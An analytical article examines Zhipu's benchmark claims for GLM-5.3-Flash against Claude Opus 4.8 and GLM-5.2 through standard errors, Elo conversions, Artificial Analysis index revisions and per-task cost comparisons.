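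The six benchmarks behind Zhipu's headline claim did not include NL2Repo. Including it would have made "approaching Claude Opus 4.8" less convincing, but would not have weakened the claim that Flash beats GLM-5.2.

### Z.ai Code Bench

Code Bench is Zhipu's internal coding test. Completing the task counts towards the score, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu ran version 1.0 in Claude Code 2.1.207 and reported scores of 29.0 for Flash at maximum effort and 29.5 for Opus 4.8.

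Zhipu gives no score for GLM-5.2 in its text and says only that Flash clearly beats it at every effort level. Zhipu also says that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 by 50% on Code Bench. If the test was the same and GLM-5.3 did at least as well as Flash, a rough lower bound for GLM-5.2's score is 29.0/1.5, or about 19.

The test has some advantages. Scores near 29 leave plenty of room for improvement, unlike those on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The harness is Anthropic's own, which should suit Opus 4.8. If Zhipu has kept the tasks private, other companies cannot have trained on them.

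Zhipu itself, however, could have tuned Flash to its internal test, even unintentionally. A company that uses an internal test to decide which training changes to keep will gradually favor changes that raise the score on that test, even if no task ever enters the training data. Opus 4.8 had no such advantage. The comparison between Flash and GLM-5.2 is less exposed to this problem because Zhipu built both models, but it had more time to tune Flash.

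The half-point gap between Flash and Opus 4.8 is too small to interpret. If the score is a simple pass rate, its standard error would be about 4.5 points with 100 tasks and about 1.4 points with 1,000. Zhipu also doesn't state the effort level for Opus 4.8 in its text. If Opus ran at its default of "high" while Flash ran at "max", the comparison would understate what Opus 4.8 can do.

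## 26 August 2026: Zhipu's results on agentic tasks

Flash compares better with Opus 4.8 on office and tool-using work than on coding. Zhipu published five such results with the release. Flash leads Opus 4.8 on three of them and GLM-5.2 on all five, although one of its leads over GLM-5.2 is only 0.6 points.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | routine processes across business apps | 48.8 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
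| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | finished office documents | 1773 | 1504 | 1582 |
| Toolathlon Verified | tasks that require many tools | 78.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | long tasks in a command-line agent | 26.3 | 20.4 | 27.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions | 55.3 | 54.7 | 57.9 |

These figures are from Zhipu's release table, which Eden AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmark vs Gemini, DeepSeek & GPT-5.6* reproduces in full. Of the five benchmarks, Zhipu quotes only AutomationBench in the text of *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

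### AutomationBench

Zapier, which sells software that connects business apps, created AutomationBench to test whether a model can carry out office processes that involve several programs. Artificial Analysis, which runs a private set of the tasks, says they cover finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support. The apps are simulations of products such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Zendesk. In Artificial Analysis' runs, the model uses each app's API and has to find out for itself which requests the app accepts.

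In an invented example of such a task, a support manager asks the agent to mark as urgent every open ticket from a customer whose contract renews this month, and to post the list in a Slack channel. The agent searches Salesforce and finds three such customers, including Northwind Labs. It then looks up their tickets in Zendesk, where it also finds one from Northwind Foods, a different company whose contract runs until next year. It marks only the three correct tickets as urgent and posts the list.

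A program then checks the final state of the apps. Artificial Analysis divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and have to stay true. The example has four objectives, one for each ticket and one for the Slack message. Its guardrails are that the Northwind Foods ticket keeps its old priority and that no customer receives an email.

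Under Artificial Analysis' rule, an agent that meets three of the four objectives earns 75% credit. If it meets all four but also changes the Northwind Foods ticket, it earns nothing. The rule is strict, but companies that let software edit customer records have good reason to care about unwanted changes.

Flash leads GLM-5.2 by 22.6 points and Opus 4.8 by 7.8. Artificial Analysis' private set has 657 tasks. If Zhipu's set was about as large, the standard error of either difference would be less than 3 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain either lead.

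The benchmark version does not affect the comparison either, because Zhipu had already published the same scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on 14 August, also under version 1.0.6. Qubrid AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmarks* (2026) warns that scores from different versions are not comparable, because version 1.0.6 fixes how the test handles empty values.

Three other doubts remain. Zhipu's note on this test in *GLM-5.3* gives the version but no effort level for Opus 4.8. Zhipu also presumably used the tasks that Zapier has made public, which any developer can use to prepare a model. Opus 4.8 is not an especially strong baseline here, since Google's low-cost Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 52.3 in the same table.

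### How GDPval-AA turns judgments into Elo

Artificial Analysis, not Zhipu, produced the GDPval-AA ratings, so Zhipu could not choose favourable settings for its model. The 220 tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval dataset, and each takes a human expert about seven hours on average. The model receives reference files and must produce finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. It works in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' harness, where it can run code, search the web and open web pages.

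One of three leading language models then compares two submissions for the same task without seeing the makers' names. After many such comparisons, a program looks for the ratings that make the observed verdicts most likely. In the simplest form of this method, it chooses the ratings R that maximise

Σ log [1/(1 + 10^(−(R_w − R_l)/400))],

where the sum runs over all comparisons, and R_w and R_l are the ratings of the winner and the loser. The expression in square brackets is the expected win rate from the Elo formula. The current version, 2.1, also takes into account how reliable each judge is.

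According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis introduced version 2 of the benchmark on 15 June 2026 and reset the scale so that the work of human experts scores about 1,000. This is why Opus 4.8's rating could fall from 1,890 in May to 1,582 in August without the model getting worse.

For Flash against Opus 4.8, the difference is 1773 − 1582 = 191 points, which gives an expected win rate of

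1/(1 + 10^(−191/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.333) ≈ 75%.

For Flash against GLM-5.2, the difference is 269 points, and the expected win rate is

1/(1 + 10^(−269/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.213) ≈ 82%.

A judge should therefore prefer Flash's work to Opus 4.8's on about three tasks in four. The program estimates this rate from all the comparisons, including each model's results against many others. The estimate assumes that preferences are consistent, so judges who prefer model A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

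Model judges don't always behave this way, and Elo ratings can hide the problem. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examines four judges that had five criteria to apply on another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The paper reports that, on average, the criteria could not explain about 55% of the variation in the judges' verdicts. After conversion to Elo, the criteria appeared to explain all of it.

### Can a model judge office work?

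Comparison with human experts gives some reason to doubt these ratings. If expert work is rated 1000, the formula gives expected win rates against the experts of 97% for Opus 4.8 and 99% for Flash. When human professionals graded the original GDPval tasks, the best model of an earlier generation won or tied about 74% of the time. Newer models are better, but part of the difference could come from the judges.

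The day after version 2 came out, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI at work, objected to the use of AI judges and found the human rating unclear, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). He had also criticised the earlier version because Google's Gemini was the only judge, gentic.news reported.

Artificial Analysis has addressed part of this criticism. It said it had tested the single judge for self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work, and in version 2 it replaced that judge with the panel of three. It also uses a panel in a related test, AA-Briefcase, where it says this reduces bias towards models from the judge's own family. The AA-Briefcase judges that compare submissions come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If GDPval-AA v2 used a similar panel, self-preference would have helped Opus 4.8 and couldn't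 explain Flash's lead.

A panel doesn't correct biases that all three judges share. Older judge models often preferred the longer of two answers. Recent ones do this much less, and some prefer the shorter answer when the content is the same. Formatting and tone are a bigger problem, because they still influence judges strongly and remain after the models' names are removed. Judges are also less reliable on questions they could not answer themselves, so they may miss a wrong assumption in a complicated financial model.

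Style could matter especially for Flash. Zhipu says that the model's vision helps it judge how its own work looks, and recommends having it check finished slides for overlapping elements and badly cropped images. GLM-5.2 can't do this because it has no vision, and Stirrup offers its image viewer only to models with vision. Some of any advantage this gave Flash would be real, since clients also prefer slides where the text fits.

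But vision is probably not the main reason for the gain over GLM-5.2. Like GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 can't process images, yet Zhipu's card lists it at 1769, four points below Flash. Post-training alone evidently raised GLM-5.3's rating about 260 points above GLM-5.2's.

Bias would also have to be large to account for Flash's whole lead over Opus 4.8. If the two models' work were equally good, each would win 50 of 100 comparisons. For Flash to win 75, judges would have to give it 25 extra wins for reasons unrelated to quality. They might do so if they cared a great deal about style, but a slight preference would not be enough.

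### The three closer tests

On Toolathlon Verified, Flash leads GLM-5.2 by 18.5 points and Opus 4.8 by 2.2. For the GLM-5.3 table, Zhipu obtained all scores through the benchmark's official evaluation service and averaged three runs, which is fairer than each company using its own settings. Even so, a 2.2-point lead is weak evidence that Flash is better than Opus 4.8. With 100 tasks, for example, the standard error of each score would be about 4 points.

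Toolathlon also no longer separates the leading models well. Apart from GLM-5.2, all seven models in the GLM-5.3 table scored between 72.5 and 76.5. Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger model, scored 1.5 points below Opus 4.8.

Agents' Last Exam is harder to interpret because Zhipu published two different sets of scores within twelve days.

| Agents' Last Exam | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August table | 23.8 | 25.7 |
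| 26 August table | 20.4 | 27.0 |

Flash's 26.3 is 0.7 points below the newer score for Opus 4.8 and 0.6 above the older one. The change in GLM-5.2's score is probably not a copying error by Eden AI, because the model reseller CometAPI also lists 20.4 on its page *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The older scores match 25 and 27 solved tasks out of 105. The newer ones don't match any whole number of tasks out of 105, so Zhipu may have changed the scoring, the number of runs or the set of tasks.

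The discrepancy matters little for the comparison with Opus 4.8. With 105 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so Flash and Opus 4.8 are effectively tied. Even Flash's 5.9-point lead over GLM-5.2 is only about one standard error of the difference.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. In this version the model being tested may use tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades the answers. Grading is easier for it here than on GDPval-AA because it only has to decide whether an answer matches the reference.

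Flash leads GLM-5.2 by only 0.6 points on this test and trails Opus 4.8 by 2.6 points. The text-only part of the exam has 2,158 questions, so the standard error of each score is about one point. Chance could easily explain the lead and might also explain the deficit.

The models may not have answered the same questions, either. In a copy of Zhipu's June table on the site AlphaNeural, the 57.9 for Opus 4.8 has an asterisk and the 54.7 for GLM-5.2 doesn't. In Zhipu's February model card, *GLM-5*, an asterisk marked scores on the full exam, including questions with images, while scores without one covered only the text questions. If Zhipu kept this convention, Opus 4.8 answered the full exam and GLM-5.2 answered only the text questions.

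Flash's smaller size may explain why it gained so little here. GLM-5.3, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 62.5 on this test, 7.2 points more than Flash. The two models scored almost the same on AutomationBench and GDPval-AA. A smaller model can store fewer facts, which probably matters more for answering expert questions than for updating a customer record.

### How the choice of tests shapes the average

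Zhipu's phrase "approaching Claude Opus 4.8 overall" combines wins and losses. The six tests in its headline chart, as listed on the *GLM-5.3-Flash* download page, split evenly:

- Flash is ahead on DeepSWE (by 5.4 points), AutomationBench (7.8 points) and GDPval-AA (191 Elo points).
- Flash is behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (0.7 points), Agents' Last Exam (0.7 points) and Humanity's Last Exam (2.6 points).

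The wins are larger than the losses, so "approaching" is a cautious description of these six results. The comparison changes depending on which tests are included. The averages below use Zhipu's own figures and weight every test equally. All but the last exclude GDPval-AA, because its score is an Elo rating, not a percentage.

| Tests included | Flash | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline tests without GDPval-AA | 55.6 | 53.8 |
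| The same plus NL2Repo | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| The same plus NL2Repo and Toolathlon | 59.0 | 59.3 |
| All eight, including Z.ai Code Bench | 55.2 | 55.5 |
| All eight plus GDPval-AA as a win rate (75 to 25) | 57.4 | 52.1 |

Adding NL2Repo alone puts Opus 4.8 ahead, and adding GDPval-AA reverses the order again. None of these averages is correct for every user, because the relevant tests depend on the work. A company that wants an agent to update its customer records has little use for a test of building software from scratch, but that test may matter more to a software company.

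Zhipu left NL2Repo, which Flash lost, out of its headline chart, but it also left out Toolathlon, on which Flash beat both other models.

Eden AI's count of nine wins for Flash over Opus 4.8 covers all fifteen tests that Zhipu published, but Zhipu's claim is about the nine coding and agentic tests. Flash won four of those and lost five. Its other five wins came from the six tests of image, video and document understanding.

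The wins on office work are also weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. Flash outscores even Fable 5 on AutomationBench, GDPval-AA and Toolathlon, where Zhipu's mid-August table lists Fable 5 at 46.2, 1743 and 74.7. Yet Fable 5 leads Flash by 6.3 points on DeepSWE and by 8.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Flash appears to be unusually good at this kind of office work for a model of its overall ability.

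The comparison with GLM-5.2 depends much less on which tests are included. Flash scores higher on every coding and agentic test in Zhipu's release, so leaving some out would change the size of its average lead, but Flash would still be ahead. "Often by a wide margin" is fair for DeepSWE, AutomationBench, GDPval-AA and Toolathlon. The margins on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Agents' Last Exam and Humanity's Last Exam are small enough to be due to chance.

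## Artificial Analysis's index, August to December 2026

Zhipu chose the tests that went into its own averages. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index, so a model's maker doesn't choose the tests or their weights. Qubrid reports that Flash scored 57 on version 4.1.1, the current version when Flash came out. Opus 4.8 also scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 53, with all three models at maximum effort.

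The 53 for GLM-5.2 needs confirming, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had listed the model at 51 in July. Two accounts from August support the higher figure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 60, seven points above GLM-5.2, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 17 August that GLM-5.2 was one point ahead of a model with 52. The models hadn't changed since July, but on 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three tests to a better grader model and updated a fourth, which raised scores slightly.

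At release, Artificial Analysis's independent results supported both of Zhipu's claims, but they are not precise enough to rank Flash and Opus 4.8. Two of the most heavily weighted tests in the index, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a banking test, have fewer than 100 tasks each and together make up 30% of the total score. The choice of tasks in those two tests alone gives each model's total an uncertainty of about one point. Flash's four-point lead over GLM-5.2 is probably real, but Flash and Opus 4.8 both scored 57, and either could be slightly better.

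### What the score of 57 combines

Nine tests went into version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) had published their weights in June with version 4.1.

| Test | What it measures | Weight | In Zhipu's table for Flash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | finished office documents | 20% | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 16% | yes, with other settings |
| τ³-Banking | customer service at a bank | 14% | no |
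| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 12% | yes, but with tools |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge | 12% | no |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 8% | no |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 6% | no |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 6% | no |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 6% | no |

The three tests that also appear in Zhipu's table make up 48% of the index, but only the GDPval-AA rating is the same measurement in both. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis used the neutral harness Terminus 2 and normally stopped a model after two hours, while Zhipu ran Flash in Claude Code for up to six hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis asked the text questions without tools.

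Unlike a typical quiz, AA-Omniscience bases a third of its weight on how rarely a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. A model that admits ignorance does better on that part than one that guesses.

Since the index is a weighted average, a lead of d points on a test with weight w adds w × d points to the total. Two models tie when their weighted leads cancel out. Flash and Opus 4.8 probably tied this way, and figures from the earlier sections suggest how.

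| Test | Flash minus Opus 4.8 | Weight | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | +9.6 | 20% | +1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | −9.0 | 16% | −1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −2.6 | 12% | −0.3 |
| Together | | 48% | +0.2 |

The first row converts Flash's lead of 191 Elo points so that it can be averaged with percentages. The table assumes the conversion that Artificial Analysis uses for a similar test, AA-Briefcase, which subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. The Terminal-Bench difference comes from Vals AI, which also used Terminus 2, and the last difference comes from Zhipu's runs with tools.

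This rough reconstruction mixes results from three testers and leaves out half of the index. The GDPval-AA row is also uncertain because Artificial Analysis rated Opus 4.8 at 1,638 in June and 1,582 in August. Using the June rating shrinks Flash's advantage from 1.9 index points to about 1.4. It is still plausible that Flash gains about as much on office documents as it loses on terminal work and expert questions.

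### September: more private tests

Nine days after Flash's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with version 4.2. It explained that GPQA Diamond had become too easy to distinguish leading models, and that too much of the index consisted of public tests, which developers can train for. Tests with private questions or answers make up 40% of the new version's weight, about double their earlier share.

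Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests of professional work:

- AA-Briefcase imitates business projects that run for several weeks. The agent searches thousands of emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other files, without internet access, and has up to 500 turns to produce its documents. The tasks are private.
- GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all. An answer earns credit only if it meets every one of the criteria that experts wrote for it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, managed this on 33.2% of the tasks.

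Version 4.3 of the index followed on 7 September. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the banking test with its own private set of AutomationBench tasks. These changes brought the private share of the index to 45%. Flash now scored 42.

Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone lowered the index score of Anthropic's Opus 5 by four points. Opus 5 solved 89% of the older version and 49% of the newer one, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and both versions had a weight of 10% in September. Other models lost a similar amount over the two September revisions combined, regardless of developer.

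| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | 42 | −15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 | 42 | −15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 39 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

GLM-5.2's score of 39 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 shrank only from four points to three, even though much more of the index was now private. This is some of the best evidence for Zhipu's first claim. If Flash had beaten GLM-5.2 mainly because its training data contained public test questions, its lead should have shrunk much more.

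The full-size GLM-5.3 also did well on the private AutomationBench tasks, scoring 62.2% behind GPT-6 Astra (68.5%) and Grok 4.6 (66.7%). At least for GLM-5.3, then, Zhipu's strong AutomationBench results in August probably did not come only from optimizing for the public tasks.

It is less certain that Flash would still have tied with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 lost fewer points than the models from OpenAI and Zhipu. Fable 5 lost the least, going from 60 on version 4.1 to 50 on version 4.3. A high starting score doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol started at about the same level as Fable 5 and ended three points lower. If Opus 4.8 had lost 10 to 12 points, like Opus 5 and Fable 5, it would have scored 45 to 47 and been ahead of Flash. If it had lost 14 or 15, like the OpenAI and Zhipu models, the tie would have held.

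### Version 5: four equal parts

In October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, which has four categories with 25% each.

| Category | Test | Weight | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | routine processes across business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | questions about long documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | changes to open-source software |
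| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 10% | command-line work |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | scientific work in a terminal |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | research-level physics |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | factual knowledge |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam |

Several of these tests are strict as well as difficult. FrontierCode, for example, measures whether a change is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. The company Cognition built it with open-source maintainers. A solution must pass hidden tests and a review by a language model, and it scores zero if it fails any essential check. Artificial Analysis kept only the 40 hardest of CritPt's 70 problems.

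Artificial Analysis' page *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists Flash at 28 on version 5.0.2 of the index. Its page *GLM-5.3* lists the larger model at 32 on version 5.0.1. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model from Anthropic, scored 36 in early November, also on version 5. The patch versions differ little. One patch updated the grading of the physics problems, and the next moved Terminal-Bench from 4.0 to 4.1.

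Flash's score fell from 57 to 28 because the index changed. The model's parameters have been public since August, and anyone who runs the same file gets the same model. GLM-5.3 fell almost as far, from 60 to 32, and the highest scores fall whenever Artificial Analysis replaces easy tests. VentureBeat reported that they dropped from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 was introduced in January. Flash's 28 is meaningful only in comparison with other version 5 scores, such as the median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size.

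However, the new tests seem to suit Flash somewhat less than the old ones did. Version 5 no longer includes GDPval-AA, which had 20% of the weight in August and was the test on which Flash beat Opus 4.8 most clearly. It also gives more weight to factual knowledge, where Flash's smaller size is a disadvantage. Flash was three points behind GLM-5.3 in August and is now four behind, a larger gap relative to their scores, which are about half what they were. The scores are rounded, so the wider gap is only slight evidence that the new tests suit Flash less.

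Haiku 5.5's eight-point lead is easier to interpret because both scores are on the new scale. Haiku 5.5 didn't exist when Zhipu compared Flash with Opus 4.8.

### Can the tie with Opus 4.8 be rechecked?

Opus 4.8 has no version 5 score. Artificial Analysis marks the model as deprecated and recommends Anthropic's Opus 5 instead. It still measures Opus 4.8's speed, but every 18 hours instead of every 6. Its page for the model has no results on FrontierCode or Terminal-Bench-Science, which make up 30% of the version 5 score. The current index therefore can't confirm or refute the August tie.

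Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, a method from educational testing used to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar index that estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark.

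In a common version of the method, the expected score of a model with capability C on a test with difficulty D is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that an old test has difficulty 0, a new one has difficulty 2, and a is 1 for both. A model that took only the old test and scored 73% has a capability of about 1. A model that took only the new test and scored 27% also has a capability of about 1. The two are equally capable, although one score is nearly three times the other. The difficulties themselves come from models that took both tests.

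The Progress Index can compare Opus 4.8 with models that took newer tests, but it can't fully replace a new run, because much of the evidence about Opus 4.8 would be the same results that produced the tie at 57. A single capability number also hides uneven strengths like Flash's. If Flash is unusually good at office work, the method treats part of that as general capability and the rest as noise. The tie dates from August and comes from an index that no longer exists. A proper recheck would require running Opus 4.8 on the version 5 tests.

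### One fortieth of the price?

The claim that Flash costs one fortieth as much as Opus 4.8 is roughly right for token prices, but it was right for the average cost per index task only during a temporary half-price offer.

| | Flash | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 ÷ Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $0.15 | $5.00 | 33 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.03 | $0.50 | 17 |
| Output, per million tokens | $0.50 | $25.00 | 50 |
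| Artificial Analysis' standard mix, per million tokens | $0.10 | $3.85 | 38 |
| Index task in summer 2026, list price | $0.09 | $1.80 | 20 |
| Index task in summer 2026, half price | $0.045 | $1.80 | 40 |

Providers charge much less for cached input, which is text they have already processed and can reuse, such as the earlier part of an agent's transcript. Flash's discount is 80% and Opus 4.8's is 90% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Flash's price advantage is smallest on cached tokens. Artificial Analysis's standard mix assumes 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. For that mix, Opus 4.8 costs 38 times as much as Flash.

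Long agentic tasks use far more input tokens than output tokens. The model has no memory between steps, so the harness resends the whole transcript each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step task sends about 5 million input tokens in total, and doubling the steps to 200 quadruples that to about 20 million. In the version 5 tests, Flash used 9.74 billion input tokens and 124 million output tokens, so output was just over 1% of the total.

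If 95% of this input was cached, Flash's tokens would cost about $410 at list prices, and the same tokens would cost about $10,200 at Opus 4.8's prices. The ratio is then 25 instead of 38. The two models would not use the same number of tokens, but the calculation shows why a ratio based on list prices can overstate the saving on agentic work.

Cost per task depends on the number of tokens used and their price. Artificial Analysis estimated it at $0.09 for Flash in August and $1.80 for Opus 4.8 in late July, so Opus costs 20 times as much as Flash at Flash's normal price and 40 times as much with the half-price offer. The two estimates come from slightly different versions of the index, 4.1 and 4.1.1, but this can hardly explain a factor of two.

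The ratio also depends on the kind of task. On DeepSWE, Flash cost $0.24 per attempt and Opus 4.8 cost $13.22, or 55 times as much. If the $0.24 reflected the half-price offer, the ratio at normal prices would be about 28. For most users, Flash was probably 20 to 50 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

Flash was also much cheaper than GLM-5.2, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists at $0.44 per task in August, about five times Flash's cost. The July estimate for GLM-5.2 was $0.32. These estimates change even when the model doesn't, because Artificial Analysis updates them with current measurements of how much input providers take from the cache. Artificial Analysis says in a notice that it also changed its method on 30 July, which raised the estimates slightly.

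### Cheap tokens, long tasks

On version 5.0.2, an average task costs $0.58 with Flash, more than six times the August figure. The list price is the same, so the increase comes from new tests that require longer work and from a change in how Artificial Analysis averages costs. In June the company divided the total cost by the number of tasks. Its current pages weight each test's average cost by the test's share of the index, so long agentic tests now have a large influence on the result.

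| | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, cost per task | $0.09 | $0.25 | $0.58 |
| GLM-5.3, cost per task | $0.68 | – | $5.01 |

GLM-5.3's cost rose more than sevenfold, so Flash has kept its price advantage over the larger model. There is no version 5 cost for Opus 4.8. Its old cost of $1.80 is only about three times Flash's new $0.58, but the old figure is for shorter tasks.

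In September, Flash had the same score on version 4.3 as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and cost 18% as much per task. GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than Flash, at $0.18 per task, but scored four points lower.

The same page gives an average time of 42.7 minutes per version 5 task for Flash, about three times the median for comparable models. GLM-5.3 averages 22.7 minutes, although it has more than twice as many active parameters. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens a model writes per task by the speed at which the provider delivers them. They exclude the time a computer spends compiling code or running tests.

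Flash takes longer per task than GLM-5.3 mainly because it generates tokens more slowly, at 52 per second compared with 87. Multiplying these speeds by the time per task gives about 133,000 output tokens for Flash and 118,000 for GLM-5.3, so Flash also generates 12% more tokens. At the 85 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measures for Opus 4.8, Flash's 133,000 tokens would take 26 minutes.

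Flash is slow even though it does little arithmetic per token. Eden AI, which reported about 50 tokens per second at launch, points out that speed also depends on the provider's hardware, load and batching. Batching, which means processing many customers' requests together, lowers the cost per token by making better use of expensive processors, but each customer may wait longer for the next token. Flash's low price may therefore come partly from batching that makes it slower. More than 20 companies host the model, and customers can choose a faster host or run it on their own machines, usually at a higher cost.

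Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes per task in June, but this isn't comparable with Flash's 42.7 minutes because Opus was tested on version 4.1, which had much shorter tasks. Opus's answers weren't unusually short, at about 34,000 output tokens per task in mid-August, compared with 32,000 for GLM-5.2 and 41,000 for GLM-5.3, according to Artificial Analysis.

At low effort, GLM-5.3 finishes an average version 5 task in 12.7 minutes instead of 22.7, but its score drops from 32 to 23. Flash would presumably face a similar trade-off. At maximum effort, Flash suits work that can run overnight or in many parallel copies, where a 40-minute wait does little harm. For a developer who waits for each result, the lost time may outweigh the savings on tokens.

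## September to November 2026: independent tests

Outside testers ran both Flash and Opus 4.8 on several coding tests, which allows a more direct comparison than an index that no longer covers Opus 4.8. Flash beat Opus 4.8 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Their scores on a set of Ruby on Rails tasks were too close to separate. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 both beat Flash in Vals AI's runs of the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, the only test where Opus 4.8 scored higher than Flash. Flash scored well above GLM-5.2 on the Rails tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

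### Terminal-Bench 4.0

The Terminal-Bench team gave each model five attempts at each of 66 tasks. On the team's leaderboard, Flash succeeded in 35.8% of attempts (118 of 330) and Opus 4.8 in 23.6% (78 of 330). GLM-5.2 is not listed, but it had solved only 5.1% of version 3.0, so it would almost certainly have finished far behind Flash.

The test conditions were unusually even. Both models ran in Claude Code, which should favor Opus 4.8 if it favors either model, and both had eight hours per task. Opus 4.8 ran at maximum effort. The leaderboard lists Flash's effort as "none", which probably means that the testers left it at the default, which is also "max".

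Flash also used fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, with 2.9 billion for the whole run (roughly 9 million per attempt) against 6.4 billion (roughly 19 million per attempt). Most of these were presumably transcript resent at each step, so Flash either took fewer steps or kept its transcripts shorter.

The leaderboard lists a margin of error of ±3.5 points for Flash and ±3.6 for Opus 4.8. These margins cover only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks, not the variation that would come from choosing different tasks.

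The printed margins contain enough information to estimate the missing part. Let p be the share of attempts solved, n the number of tasks and m the number of attempts at each. The variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), has two components. W is the average variation between attempts at the same task, and B is the variation between easy and hard tasks. The two standard errors are then

SE (same tasks) = √(W/(n × m))

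SE (new tasks) = √((B + W/m)/n).

If ±3.5 is a 95% interval, Flash's standard error on the same tasks is 3.5/1.96, or about 1.8 points. With 66 tasks and five attempts per task, W is about 0.105. Since p(1 − p) is 0.230, B is about 0.125, and the standard error for new tasks is √((0.125 + 0.021)/66), or 4.7 points. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives 3.7 points.

| | Flash | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
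|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 35.8 | 23.6 | 12 |
| Standard error, same 66 tasks | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Standard error, new tasks of the same kind | 4.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Flash's lead is almost five standard errors on the first measure and two on the second. Flash is therefore almost certainly better at these 66 tasks, and the evidence is fairly strong that it would also lead on 66 similar ones. The standard error of 6.0 is probably too high, because it doesn't account for both models attempting the same tasks.

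Broken tasks are another possible source of error, since an agent that fails one looks the same as an agent that can't do the work. Before launch, an automated review checks each task against 35 criteria, such as whether a reader can work out from the instruction alone what the tests require. Justin Bauer, a Snorkel AI researcher who reviews tasks for the benchmark, later checked whether the hardest ones were solvable and described the results in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). Most were solvable, but in a few the instructions and the tests disagreed, or the time limit was too short for the reference solution. All of these had passed the earlier checks. Version 4.0 fixed some of the faults and left others for later versions. Both models fail an unsolvable task, so these faults are more likely to have narrowed the gap between them than to have created it.

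The eight-hour limit came from a similar check. According to Terminal-Bench, the team ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than the tasks seemed to need, then chose limits high enough not to affect the scores. This matters for Flash because many hosts serve it slowly.

Prior exposure to the tasks is harder to rule out. The team published version 3.0 in July, after Opus 4.8 came out and before Flash did, and most of its tasks are still in version 4.0. Zhipu could have trained on them or on close imitations. The team did remove two tasks because their solutions had become public. But a late release doesn't guarantee a high score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both came out in September and solved 19.1% and 16.4% of the tasks, less than Opus 4.8.

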